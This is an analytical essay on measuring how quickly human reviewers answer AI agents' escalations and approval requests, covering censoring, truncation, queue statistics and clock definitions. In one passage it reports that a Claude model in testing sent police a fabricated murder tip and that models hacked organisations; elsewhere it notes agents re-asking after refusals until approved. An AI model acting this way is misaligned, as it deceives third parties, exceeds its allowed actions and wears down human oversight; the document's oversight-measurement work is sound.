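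### Weighting the requests that stayed

*Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting* uses measured differences between requests instead of the single number $\rho$. It weights each request that stayed in the queue by one divided by its probability of having stayed, so those that resemble the requests that left count more.

If the analyst uses no information about the requests, the method gives the same estimate as Kaplan-Meier, which spreads the weight of C and E equally among the requests still waiting.

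Now suppose that C, F, G, I and J asked to change a live system and the other five asked to change a test copy. C's weight is now shared equally among only the other four live-system requests, so F has a weight of 5/4. F is the only live-system request that was answered, and the three answers in the test group each count as 1. The total is 4.25 out of ten, so the estimate falls from 45.1% to 42.5%.

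With a larger log, an analyst would use many characteristics at once. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024), in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, describe the usual procedure. A regression model estimates each case's probability of leaving during each interval, given its characteristics up to then. If $p_{ik}$ is that probability for request $i$ in interval $k$, the weight after $v$ intervals is

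$$W_{iv} = \prod_{k=1}^{v} \frac{1}{1 - p_{ik}}$$

The method needs a record of everything that affects both withdrawals and answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, suggests that recording the type of permission isn't enough, because participants could find the same permission acceptable or unacceptable depending on its scope, the task and the environment. An analyst would therefore also want to know which files or folders the agent asked to access and whether the system was live.

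Some of these characteristics change during the wait. On transplant waiting lists, a patient's latest blood results affect both the risk of death and the chance of leaving the list. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* corrects for this with weights, because adjusting only for older results leaves the risk of death linked to the chance of leaving the list. An escalation's risk score can also change if the agent keeps working on other parts of the task, so logging only the original score may not be enough.

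No statistical test can show that the list of characteristics is complete. *Proximal Survival Analysis to Handle Dependent Right Censoring* (2022) says that for competing events in particular, the relevant differences "can hardly ever be captured by measured covariates". Xuan and colleagues are more optimistic about imperfect weights. In their simulated trials, weighting did better than simple censoring in most scenarios, even with some characteristics missing. The exception was an unusual case in which two sources of bias happened to cancel out.

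Weighting also fails when a request is certain to leave, because the weight is one divided by the probability of staying, which is zero. This happens at the deadline of a fixed timer and when Overslash automatically removes an agent's oldest request. When a request is very likely but not certain to leave, the weights can be huge, so a few unusual requests dominate the result. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025), in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, studied "stabilised" weights, which often give narrower confidence intervals. However, the simplest kind, which adjusts only for time, doesn't change a Kaplan-Meier estimate at a given moment.

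### Beyond the longest timer

If every request expires after 60 minutes, the records can't show what reviewers would do in minute 61. This would be true even with a million requests and no withdrawals. *A nonparametric instrumental approach to endogeneity in competing risks models* (2021) states the general rule that the data determine the survival function only up to the longest possible censoring time.

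An analyst can extend the curve by assuming a model, but very different models may fit the same hour of data. The ten requests waited 242 minutes in total and got four answers. If the answer rate is constant, at 4/242 per minute, then 14% of requests would still be unanswered after two hours. But reviewers answered nothing in the last 40 minutes of the log. If the rate drops to zero after minute 20, the unanswered share stays at about 55% forever.

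Some systems already have longer records. Joshi found that four of the five harnesses tested let approval requests wait indefinitely. Logs from those four could show what people do after an hour, though the users and tasks may differ from those at a company with a timer.

Combining one company's requests can also mislead if they have different timers. If riskier requests have shorter timers, as on Ascend, the late part of the combined curve mostly describes low-risk requests.

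### Assigning timers at random

A company can break the link between the timer and the request by choosing each timer at random. Suppose it gives 100 requests a timer of 30 minutes, 100 a timer of 60 and 100 a timer of 120, and nobody withdraws any. Reviewers answer 120 of the 300 within half an hour. Of the 120 requests with longer timers that are still waiting, they answer 24 by the end of the hour. That leaves 48 requests with two-hour timers, of which they answer 12. The unanswered share after two hours is

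$$\frac{180}{300} \times \frac{96}{120} \times \frac{36}{48} = 0.36$$

Expiry now counts as independent censoring because the short timers were assigned purely at random. The curve extends to two hours, and requests with short timers still make its early part more precise. Withdrawals would need the same treatment as before.

This works only if people behave the same way whatever the timer, and they may not. For *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* (2021), Knowles, Servátka and colleagues wrote to 3,276 people in New Zealand and offered to give $10 to charity if they completed a five-minute survey. They randomly gave each person a one-week deadline, a one-month deadline or no deadline.

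| Deadline | Responses in the first three days | Final response rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| One week | 34 | 6.59% |
| One month | 21 | 5.53% |
| None | 41 | 8.32% |

In the first three days, before any deadline had passed, people with a month to reply sent only about half as many responses as people with no deadline, though the groups were almost the same size. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, and the early responses should have been similar if a deadline only ended the wait. A small burst of replies also came in the last few days of the month. An analyst who treated the deadlines only as censoring and combined the three groups would get a curve that didn't describe any of them.

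Results from strangers answering a letter may not apply to reviewers at work, and even the direction of a deadline's effect is uncertain. Knowles and colleagues cite an experiment by Tversky and Shafir in which students were paid to return a questionnaire. With a five-day deadline, 60% returned it, compared with 42% given three weeks and 25% given no deadline. A company would have to test its own reviewers, and the simplest check is to compare the groups before the shortest timer runs out. In the example, if the timers don't affect how quickly reviewers respond, they should answer about 40 requests in each group during the first half hour.

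The groups can also affect each other. Reviewers who see the time left on each request may handle those with short timers first, so requests with long timers wait longer than they would if every timer were long. Hiding the timers reduces this problem. The company could also give a whole team the same timer for a randomly chosen week, but it would then need many weeks to tell the effect of the timer from ordinary variation.

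If reviewers react to the timer, removing it for a random set of requests or weeks would show how long they take without one. The agent must be able to wait safely for their response, which rules out some urgent actions.

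## How do the edges of a reporting period distort the figures?

Published figures usually cover a week, a month or a quarter, but a request can begin in one period and end in the next. Censoring at the data cut distorts the figures, but they also depend on which period each request is assigned to, how the analyst treats requests that were already open when the period began, and whether all of the period's problems have been found.

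### Raised this week or closed this week?

An analyst can calculate a weekly expiry rate as a *cohort rate*, by following the requests raised that week until they close and finding the share that expire. A *period rate* instead divides all the expiries that happen during the week, whenever the requests were raised, by the number of requests raised that week. Period rates are popular because they are ready as soon as the week ends.

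Suppose that in a new system, 30% of requests always expire when a seven-day timer runs out, and reviewers answer the rest within minutes. Nobody withdraws a request.

| Week | Requests raised | Expiries during the week | Expiries ÷ raised | Expiries ÷ closed | Cohort rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 18% | 30% |
| 3 | 400 | 60 | 15% | 18% | 30% |
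| 4 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 46% | 30% |
| 5 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The 60 expiries in week 3 come from the 200 requests raised in week 2. Dividing them by week 3's 400 requests gives 15%, half the true rate. In week 4, the volume falls back to 200 requests while 120 of week 3's requests expire, so the rate jumps to 60%. A manager might look for a reason why reviewers had suddenly stopped responding, though their behaviour hadn't changed. Dividing by closures makes the swing smaller but doesn't remove it.

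A period rate can exceed 100%, because requests that expire in one period may have been raised in an earlier one. Suppose agents raise 200 requests on Friday and 20 on Saturday, all with a 24-hour timer, and 30% expire. Friday's requests produce 60 expiries on Saturday, and dividing those by Saturday's 20 new requests gives a period rate of 300%.

The size of the error depends on how much the volume changes over the length of the timer. If a share $p$ of requests expire after a time $c$, and volume grows exponentially at rate $r$, the period rate is

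$$p\,e^{-rc}$$

because today's expiries come from a time when the volume was smaller by a factor of $e^{-rc}$. With volume doubling every week and a seven-day timer, this factor is one half. With a 60-minute timer and the same growth, the period rate would be 29.9% instead of 30%, and nobody need worry about it.

A cohort rate takes time to settle. The rate for week 3 isn't final until the end of week 4, although the Aalen-Johansen estimator can give a provisional one sooner. Period counts remain the right measure of workload. Anthropic's figure of about 50 human reviews a week measures how much reviewing people did, but some of those reviews may concern actions from earlier weeks. If the number of agents is growing quickly, dividing a week's reviews by that week's flagged actions would make the share that people review look too small.

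### Requests that were open when the period began

Suppose the ten-request log began at 9:00 and an eleventh request, K, had been waiting since 8:30. A reviewer answered K at 9:05, after 35 minutes.

K waited 35 minutes for an answer, so starting its clock at 9:00 and recording 5 minutes would be a mistake. Recording 35 minutes and treating K like the other requests would also be a mistake, since K is in the log only because it was still open at 9:00. If a reviewer had answered a request from 8:30 at 8:40, the log would not include it. K therefore provides no information about how often reviewers answer requests in the first 30 minutes.

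Statisticians call this *left truncation*, meaning that a case can appear in the records only if its event came after observation began. The remedy is *delayed entry*. Let $L_i$ be the time that request $i$ had already waited when observation of it began, which is zero for a request raised during the period. The at-risk set becomes

$$R(t) = \{\, i : L_i < t \le X_i \,\}$$

so K joins the set after minute 30 and leaves it at minute 35. Its clock still starts at 8:30.

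| Treatment of K | At risk from minute | Answer at minute | Estimated share unanswered after 30 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clock restarted at 9:00 | 0 | 5 | 49.9% |
| Full wait, no delayed entry | 0 | 35 | 59.7% |
| Full wait, delayed entry | 30 | 35 | 54.9% |

Restarting the clock makes reviewers look too fast, but leaving out delayed entry makes them look too slow, because it counts K in the denominators at minutes 10 and 20 (and earlier), when K could not have been among the answers. With delayed entry, the estimate at 30 minutes is the same as it was without K. At minute 35, K is one of four requests at risk, and its answer lowers the curve from 54.9% to 41.1%.

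Delayed entry can make the start of a curve unstable. If most of the requests had already been waiting when the log began, the at-risk set for the first few minutes may contain only one request. If a reviewer answers it at once, the curve drops to zero and stays there, whatever happens to the requests that enter later. An analyst can avoid this by starting the curve at a waiting time at which several requests were under observation. The result then applies only to requests that last at least that long.

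All this requires the original start times. A company that moves to new approval software may import its pending requests with the import date as their start date, which makes their waits look shorter than they were. If the original times are lost, the analyst can leave out all requests raised before the period. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the rule depends on when a request began and not on how long it waited. But it loses information about long waits, which matters for approvals like Cloudflare's that can stay open for months.

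### Problems that nobody has found yet

At the other end of the period, failures that nobody has discovered by the data cut are missing from the log. The analyst doesn't know there is anything to count, whereas a request still open at the cut at least has a row. This is *right truncation*. A failure that happens at time $s$ and takes time $D$ to find appears in the records only if $s + D$ falls before the data cut.

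Suppose half of an AI system's failures take 10 days to find and half take 90. If the system has been running for 60 days, the log can contain only failures that took 10 days to find. The average time to discovery appears to be 10 days instead of 50, and a reader would also conclude that every failure is found within two weeks.

A longer reporting period reduces the error, but slowly. If one failure of each kind happens every day, the log after 180 days contains 170 failures that took 10 days to find and 90 that took 90 days. Their average is 37.7 days, still well below the true average of 50.

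Right truncation also creates false trends. In the 180-day log, the true delays never changed, but logged failures from the first 90 days took 50 days to find on average, while those from later days took 10. A chart by date of failure would suggest that detection had become five times as fast. If the analyst charts the same failures by date of discovery, the average is 10 days up to day 90 and 50 days from then on, so detection seems to have become much slower.

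An incident at Anthropic in 2026 illustrates how long discovery can take. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of misbehaviour by its Claude models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, but the Philadelphia Police Department identified itself as one of them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), a model in an automated test sent the department an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police said that the tip was dated 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told them on 7 October.

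Discovery therefore took 72 days, and notification took another nine. A list of July's incidents compiled at the end of August, or even six weeks after the end of July, would not have included the tip. The tip did little harm because the police software had flagged it as spam, but the department called the delay "unacceptable".

The 72-day delay isn't necessarily typical. Anthropic found these cases in an internal review, so the delay depends partly on when the company looked. If the model had sent the same tip on 18 August and the company had still found it on 28 September, the delay would have been 41 days.

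How much a review covers also affects the figures. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* describes an earlier review of more than 141,000 test runs, which Anthropic disclosed in July. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, so the longest known delay in finding an incident was then about four months at most. The January incident that The Next Web reported, which took about seven months to find, was still unknown. Rigsby's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* says it was in test sessions that the first review had missed. Waiting longer would not have added it to the list unless somebody had also checked those sessions.

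### Correcting for reporting delay

If an analyst knows how quickly failures usually come to light, it is possible to estimate how many recent ones are still missing. Let $G(a)$ be the share of failures that people find within a time $a$. If a company knows of $n$ failures that happened that long ago, the estimated total is

$$\frac{n}{G(a)}$$

So if $G$ is one half after 60 days, eight known failures suggest that there were really about 16.

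The hard part is estimating $G$, because a simple average of the known delays leaves out the long ones. The usual solution is to compare groups of failures at the same age. Here is an invented example with a data cut at the end of June:

| Month of failure | Found by the end of that month | Found by one month later | Found by two months later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| May | 12 | 18 | Not yet known |
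| June | 15 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The known totals are 20, 18 and 15, so the system seems to be getting safer. But April and May together went from 22 known failures to 34 in their next month, a factor of 1.55. April then grew from 16 to 20, a factor of 1.25. Applying these factors to the later months gives

$$\text{May: } 18 \times 1.25 = 22.5 \qquad \text{June: } 15 \times \frac{34}{22} \times 1.25 = 29$$

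The corrected totals are 20, 22.5 and 29, so failures are probably rising. Insurers use the same calculation, called the chain ladder, to allow for claims that nobody has made yet.

The estimate for June depends heavily on a few dozen earlier failures and assumes that the delays haven't changed. If the company started scanning all its transcripts in June, the 15 failures might be nearly all there were, and the correction would wrongly almost double the count. Sweeps like Anthropic's are good for safety, but they make this kind of estimate less reliable.

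The correction cannot account for delays longer than the records cover, so April's total of 20 might be incomplete. In the earlier example, every failure known after 60 days had taken 10 days to find. An analyst would estimate that $G$ reaches 1 on day 10 and would not correct the count of older failures, although half of them were still undiscovered. The correction also omits failures that will never be found unless someone searches cases that nobody escalated, such as the random samples described earlier.

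### Why the open requests are mostly slow ones

Sometimes the only record is a snapshot of the queue, perhaps because the software deletes requests once they close. A snapshot overrepresents slow requests.

Suppose half of all requests take 1 minute to close and half take 59, so the mean is 30 minutes. If one request of each kind arrives every minute, then at a typical moment the queue contains one fast request and 59 slow ones. About 98% of the open requests are slow. Their mean length, from start to finish, is

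$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 59 \times 59}{60} \approx 58 \text{ minutes}$$

which is nearly twice the mean for all requests. This is *length bias*. A request that lasts 59 times as long is 59 times as likely to be open when somebody looks. In general, if requests arrive at a steady rate, the mean full length of those open at a random moment is

$$\frac{E[T^2]}{E[T]} = E[T] + \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{E[T]}$$

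where $E$ means the average over all requests and Var is the variance. The two means agree only if every request takes the same time.

The snapshot shows only how long each request has waited so far, which on average is half its full length, or 29 minutes here. The closeness to the true mean of 30 minutes is a coincidence. If every request took exactly 30 minutes, the open requests would have waited 15 minutes on average. You can't work out the average wait from the average age of a queue unless you know how much waits vary.

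An auditor who follows a snapshot of requests until they close can undo the bias by weighting each one by 1 divided by its full length. In the example, the one fast request gets a weight of 1, and the 59 slow ones get 1/59 each, or 1 in total. Fast and slow requests then count equally, and the weighted mean is 30 minutes. However, very short requests get very large weights, and a small snapshot may contain none of them.

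The bias is useful to someone who wants to read the cases that reviewers find difficult, because the open requests include plenty of them. But someone who reads only the open requests will get an overly negative impression of the service as a whole.

### Little's law as a cross-check

The size of the queue can expose an implausible average. *Little's law*, a basic result about queues, is

$$L = \lambda W$$

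where $L$ is the average number of open requests, $\lambda$ is the rate at which requests arrive and $W$ is the average time that a request stays open.

The law works because the same total can be calculated in two ways. If each open request adds one to a running total every minute, the day's total is the average number open multiplied by the number of minutes in the day. If the queue is empty at the start and end of the day, the total is also the sum of the times that all the requests spent open. Dividing both expressions by the length of the day gives the law.

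Suppose agents raise requests like those in the ten-request log at a rate of 20 an hour. The dashboard's average response time of 9 minutes would then imply a queue of about three requests, while the estimated mean time until a request ends, 29.2 minutes, would imply about ten. If people who look at the queue at random times usually find ten requests in it, 9 minutes can't be the average time a request spends there. This check needs only a count of arrivals and a count of open requests, so an outsider can often do it without seeing any response times.

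$W$ includes requests that expire or are withdrawn, so the law can't be used to work out how long reviewers take to answer. The law also requires a *steady state*, in which arrivals and departures balance over the long run. Over a short period, requests that are already open at the start or still open at the end can distort the result.

In the system with the seven-day timer, requests stay open for 2.1 days on average, since 30% last seven days and the others close almost at once. During week 3, agents raise 400 requests, or about 57 a day, and the queue grows from 60 requests to 120, with an average of 90. Dividing 90 by 57 gives 1.6 days, which is too low. In week 4, only 29 requests arrive each day and the queue shrinks from 120 to 60, again with an average of 90, so the same calculation gives 3.1 days, which is too high. A busy launch or a quiet holiday could easily cause errors like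 these.

### Reporting both views of the queue

England's National Health Service (NHS) has published monthly figures on waits for hospital treatment since 2007, and it deals with several of these problems openly. The figures cover *pathways*, each running from a referral until the patient starts treatment or leaves the queue for another reason. NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data June 2026* (2026) separates completed pathways, which ended during the month, from incomplete ones, where the patient was still waiting at the month's end. The detailed tables give waiting times for both.

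The two views can differ widely even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a queue has a target of 30 minutes, and nine requests in ten close after 1 minute while the tenth takes 59. If arrivals are steady, 90% of the requests that close during any long period meet the target. But only 57% of those open at a typical moment have waited less than 30 minutes, because slow requests make up most of the queue.

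People do confuse the share of open cases that aren't yet late with the share of cases handled on time. Healthwatch's *NHS waiting times for non-urgent care* (2026) says that 65.3% of patients "were treated within 18 weeks". In NHS England's figures, 65.3% is the share of incomplete pathways in March 2026 that had lasted up to 18 weeks, and none of those patients had started treatment. The equivalent mistake with escalations would be to tell a board that reviewers answered 65% of requests on time, when 65% of the unanswered requests weren't yet late.

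Whether a standard measures completed or incomplete waits also affects incentives. The NHS had standards for both until 2015, when it kept only the one for incomplete waits. Under a standard for completed waits, a hospital records a failure if it treats someone who has waited a year, but it records none if it leaves that person on the list. A team with a target for average response time is similarly tempted to ignore its oldest requests. Under a standard for incomplete waits, clearing old cases improves the figure.

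That standard has its own weakness. New arrivals also improve the figure, because they have barely begun to wait. Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*, reports that referrals have been rising. NHS England's count of new pathways per working day rose by 3.3% in the year to June 2026, while the share of incomplete pathways within 18 weeks rose from 61.5% to 65.8%. If the number of patients in their first 18 weeks had grown by 3.3% and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen by less than one percentage point. So most of the improvement must have another cause, such as hospitals clearing long waits or removing patients from the list.

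Little's law gives a rough average wait for the whole list. At the end of June 2026 there were 7.3 million incomplete pathways, and 1.97 million new ones had started during the month. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.7 months, or about 16 weeks. The list had shrunk by only 1.3% in a year, so the law's steady-state condition roughly holds. The median wait so far among patients still on the list was 11.9 weeks, which is consistent with a 16-week average because it is a median and those waits are unfinished.

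If you divide by the 1.66 million completed pathways instead, the answer is about 19 weeks. In a steady state the two should agree. The 312,000 pathways that make up the difference can't all have stayed on the list, since at that rate it would have grown by more than 3.5 million in a year. Most must have left without being counted as completed. NHS England publishes a balancing figure for these, called *unreported removals*:

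$$\text{open at start} + \text{started} - \text{completed} - \text{open at end}$$

The same sum works for escalations. If a month begins with 50 open requests, agents raise 400 more, the log has closing times for 380, and 40 are open at the end, then 30 are missing. They may have been withdrawn without a record, for example because the software dropped them to make room for newer ones, or the log may have a fault. Whatever the reason, an average calculated from the other requests leaves them out.

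Late and missing records also distort the figures. NHS England publishes its figures about six weeks after each month ends and generally revises them every six months. Two hospital trusts sent no data for June 2026, so NHS England used their latest usable figures, which for Sheffield were a year old. The organisations that fail to report may not be typical. When Medway's hospital trust couldn't submit data in 2015, NHS England calculated that leaving it out would have raised the national share within 18 weeks from 92.5% to 92.8%, because Medway's share was only 70.1%. Similarly, if a company's most overloaded review team was the last to upload its log, the company's figures would look too good until the log arrived, and the effect could be far larger in a company with only a few teams.

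## Which clock should measure the wait, and what counts as a response?

In the ten-request log, each wait begins when the system raises the request and, if the request is answered, ends when a person decides. Other logs start or stop the clock at other points, so two companies can publish very different response times for the same events.

Suppose an agent starts copying customer records to an outside server at 9:00. A monitor detects this at 9:12, and an alert reaches a reviewer's phone at 9:15. The reviewer opens the alert at 9:40, presses a button to acknowledge it at 9:42, and decides at 9:55 to stop the transfer. The agent loses access to the records at 10:05. The response time in minutes could be any of these:

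| Clock starts at | Until acknowledgement | Until decision | Until the decision takes effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky act (9:00) | 42 | 55 | 65 |
| Detection (9:12) | 30 | 43 | 53 |
| Notification (9:15) | 27 | 40 | 50 |
| Opening by the reviewer (9:40) | 2 | 15 | 25 |

All twelve figures are correct, but a company could report a two-minute response even though the transfer went on for more than an hour.

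### Choosing where to start and stop

To find out how much harm the agent could have done, you need the full 65 minutes. The clock has to start at the risky act, because otherwise a slow monitor doesn't count against the company. But the log must then contain the time of the act, which the company may have to reconstruct afterwards, and acts that nobody has discovered are still missing. An agent that asks permission first hasn't done anything risky yet, so the delay mostly wastes time, and the clock naturally starts at the request.

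The time from notification to opening shows whether alerts reach people, and the time from opening to decision comes closest to measuring the review itself. But a clock that starts at opening leaves out any request that nobody opens. If nobody opened requests I and J in the ten-request log, the figures would omit both expiries.

Companies can report each stage separately, but although the mean times for the stages add up to the mean total time, the medians may not add up to the median total. Suppose three requests wait 1, 2 and 30 minutes before a reviewer opens them, and the reviewer then takes 30, 2 and 1 minutes to decide. The median for each stage is 2 minutes, and adding the two gives 4. The actual totals are 31, 4 and 31 minutes, so the median total is 31. The mean is 11 minutes for each stage and 22 for the total.

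Stopping the clock at acknowledgement is useful for checking that someone has seen an alert, but it's a poor measure of response. A person can acknowledge an alert and then forget it, and software can acknowledge one automatically. The request should stay open until someone decides on it.

A decision can also take a long time to have its full effect. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which coding agents built 11 features for a phone app. Two AI models reviewed each feature, and the agents waited a total of 47 minutes for those reviews. Fixing the problems the reviewers found and retesting the features took 289 minutes, about a third of the night. A clock that stopped when each review arrived would miss most of the time that reviewing added.

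### Acknowledging an alert and taking control

A 2026 proposal for financial services would measure both the time to acknowledgement and the time to *competent control*. The second is normally longer because a person has to understand what an agent has been doing before directing it sensibly.

Researchers make a similar distinction in studies of automated driving. When a car hands control back to its driver, the driver may grip the wheel within seconds but need longer to take in the traffic and steer steadily. A shorter warning can make drivers react faster but drive worse. Researchers therefore examine both reaction time and how well people drive after a takeover.

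The parallel is closest when a monitor raises an alert about an agent that is still running. An agent that has stopped to ask permission is more like a parked car, so the reviewer can usually take time to read. Even then, the reviewer has a lot to catch up on if the agent has worked unsupervised for four hours.

Ordinary logs don't record whether the reviewer understood the escalation. A company could record when the reviewer first opens the relevant files, or ask the reviewer to state what the agent is about to do and check the answer. The second method gives better evidence, because a reviewer can open a file without understanding it, but it slows every decision down.

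### Pauses and handovers

Reviewers sometimes need more information before they can decide. Suppose an agent asks for approval at 9:00 and the reviewer replies with a question at 9:10. The agent runs some tests and answers at 9:50, and the reviewer approves the action at 10:00. The action waited 60 minutes for approval, but the measured wait is 20 minutes if the clock pauses while the agent prepares its answer, and 10 minutes if the clock restarts when the answer arrives.

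The paused clock is fairer to reviewers, who can't control how long the tests take, but it's easy to abuse because even a pointless question stops it. A log with the start and end of each pause lets an analyst calculate the wait with and without the pauses. The clock that restarts has few advantages, because it leaves out the reviewer's first 10 minutes.

Handovers cause the same difficulty. If one reviewer holds a request for 50 minutes and then passes it to a colleague who answers in 5, the request waited 55 minutes, even if the software restarts the clock for each reviewer. Five minutes is a fair figure for the colleague. The first reviewer's time is censored at 50 minutes, but this censoring is unlikely to be independent because people tend to pass on the cases they find difficult. A Kaplan-Meier curve for that reviewer would therefore probably fall too fast.

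### When an expired request comes back

An agent that still needs permission after a request expires may ask again. Suppose each request expires after 60 minutes, the agent asks again as soon as one expires, and it gets an answer 10 minutes after the third request. The log shows two expired requests and one answered in 10 minutes, but for anyone who needed the work done, it was a single request that took 130 minutes to answer.

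The remedy is to combine repeated requests for the same decision into an *episode*, which starts with the first request and ends when somebody decides, or when the agent gives up. Suppose reviewers answer a share $q$ of requests before a timer of length $c$ runs out, and those answers take $m$ minutes on average. If the agent immediately reissues every expired request until it gets an answer, and each attempt has the same chance, the mean length of an episode is

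$$c \times \frac{1-q}{q} + m$$

With $c = 60$, $q = 0.4$ and $m = 9$, the average wait per episode is 99 minutes. A dashboard that counted each request separately would show a 9-minute average response and a 60% expiry rate. Reviewers would eventually answer every episode, but they would take 11 times as long as the dashboard's average. If the agent gave up after three attempts, $0.6^3$, or about 22%, of episodes would end without an answer.

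Reissued requests also make an estimate look more precise than it is. In this example, 1,000 requests come from about 400 episodes. If a reviewer is away, all the requests in an episode may expire for the same reason, so the 1,000 requests aren't independent observations. Calculating standard errors at the episode level avoids this.

The simplest way to link requests is for the software to create an identifier for the first one and copy it to every later attempt. Without an identifier, an analyst has to look for requests from the same agent run, about the same action and target, that begin soon after an earlier request expires or is withdrawn. Matching the exact text will miss some of them, because an agent may ask again in different words, for instance after OpenClaw rejects a command that changed after approval. Looser rules can link unrelated requests, such as two separate edits to one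 file. It's worth trying several rules and checking a sample by hand to see how much the results depend on the choice.

A request that expires shortly before the data cut may not end the episode, because the agent may be about to ask again. If agents usually reissue requests within 30 minutes, the analyst should treat an episode as open until 30 minutes have passed since the last expiry.

A refusal is different because a person has made a decision. If the agent asks for the same thing again, the new request belongs to a new episode, but the log should still link the two requests because an agent that keeps asking may eventually get approval. If reviewers independently refuse a dangerous action half the time, an agent that asks up to three times has a $1 - 0.5^3$ = 87.5% chance of approval.

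### Elapsed time and staffed hours

A request that arrives in the evening may wait until morning because nobody is at work. An *elapsed clock* counts every minute of that wait. A *staffed clock* counts only the time when reviewers are on duty. If request $i$ opens at time $a_i$ and closes at time $b_i$, its staffed wait is

$$W_i = \int_{a_i}^{b_i} s(u)\,du$$

where $s(u)$ is 1 when at least one reviewer is on duty and 0 otherwise. Suppose a company has reviewers from 8 am to 7 pm. A request that arrives at 6:30 pm and gets an answer at 8:30 the next morning has waited 840 minutes on the elapsed clock but 60 on the staffed one.

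The staffed clock better measures whether people respond promptly when they're at work, but it doesn't show whether the company has enough people at work. A company with reviewers on duty for one hour a day could answer every request within one staffed hour, even though some requests waited almost 24 hours. Only the elapsed clock matters when an agent is doing damage overnight.

Duty hours should come from a rota fixed in advance. If the clock runs only while reviewers are logged in, they can stop it by logging off, and they may be most tempted to do so when the queue is unpleasant.

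Measuring waits in staffed time also changes the survival analysis. Timers usually run through the night, so if staffing ends at 7 pm, a request raised at 6:45 pm with a 60-minute timer expires after 15 staffed minutes. Some requests then expire at shorter staffed waits than those at which others are answered, so one minus Kaplan-Meier overstates the share answered, as it does when timers differ in length. A request raised at 8 pm expires with a staffed wait of zero, so dropping zero waits removes it from the analysis.

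### How much of a session do agents spend waiting?

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe human attention as the bottleneck for what the company's agents produce. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Anthropic published a figure from its own workplace showing that agents waiting for a person's input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. A summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, specifies that these were interactive sessions and that agents were waiting for instructions, confirmation or their next direction.

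The short description attached to Quiroz-Gutierrez's article gives a different denominator, attributing 80% of session *delays* to people. That would be a much weaker claim. If a 100-hour session had 10 hours of delays and people caused 8 of those hours, they would account for 80% of the delays but only 8% of the session.

Even with elapsed time as the denominator, the share doesn't reveal how quickly people usually respond. Suppose an agent works for 200 minutes and asks ten questions. Its user answers nine of them in 1 minute each, then goes home and leaves the tenth for 840 minutes. The idle share is

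$$\frac{9 + 840}{9 + 840 + 200} = 81\%$$

although 90% of the answers took a minute. The one overnight wait makes up 99% of the waiting time, a case of the length bias that also affects snapshots of a queue.

The result depends almost entirely on how the analyst treats overnight hours. Suppose the user works from 8 am to 7 pm, like the reviewers in the earlier example, and the agent works only during those hours.

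| Treatment of the overnight wait | Minutes waiting | Idle share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count all 840 minutes | 849 | 81% |
| Count only the 60 staffed minutes | 69 | 26% |
| Count no more than 30 minutes | 39 | 16% |
| Leave it out | 9 | 4% |

Neither article explains how the 80% figure accounts for sessions left open overnight. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) describes the rule for a related figure from the same study, which is that agents worked six hours in August for each hour that employees worked. That calculation excludes any wait longer than 30 minutes and assumes a 40-hour week for employees. The same rule may not apply to the 80%. If it does, the figure describes people who regularly keep agents waiting for up to half an hour, but if it doesn't, nights and weekends could account for most of the 80%.

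The idle share can also be high when people never stop working. Suppose someone supervises five agents and spends 10 minutes on each in turn, after which that agent can work alone for 10 minutes. Each agent waits for 40 minutes out of every 50, including the 10 minutes the supervisor spends on it, so the idle share is 80% even though the supervisor has no free time. With only one agent, the idle share would be 50%. Giving people more agents can therefore raise the idle share even if they work as before.

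Much of Anthropic's waiting time probably has little to do with requests for permission. The company uses *auto mode* by default for its own work with Claude Code, so an automated check decides on most actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Willison, who writes about software, quotes staff saying that "almost every single person uses auto mode" there. An agent that has finished its task and sits in an open window is also waiting for a person to give it a new instruction. That isn't an escalation, and the wait may not matter if nobody has more work for the agent. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

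Some waits matter far more than others, and reviewers may struggle to tell which. Hochstein highlights an engineer in the study who complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they report a real emergency. A reviewer who has to open every request to see how serious it is will sometimes reach the emergency last. An average that weights all requests equally would barely reflect that delay.

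Blahunka's figures show why measuring the share of idle time requires explicit rules. The model was working for only 26% of the night, but the agents were not waiting for people during the rest. Tests of the app's interface and checks in a phone simulator each took about a third of the night. Another AI agent approved the plans and managed the work. Blahunka assigned every second to a category, and when two activities overlapped, the time went to the more expensive one. The analysis still put an estimated 10% of the time in the wrong category.

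Waiting and work can overlap during human review too. If a request waits an hour for a reviewer and the agent spends 50 of those minutes on another part of the task, the request's wait is 60 minutes and the agent's idle time is 10. An analyst measuring how fast people respond needs the request's wait.

### Fast answers and careful ones

Reviewers can shorten the wait on all of these clocks by approving requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

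People can't read everything that agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all of their agents' output. For engineers and researchers, Hochstein reports 424 hours of reading for each week of agent use, at 250 words a minute, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

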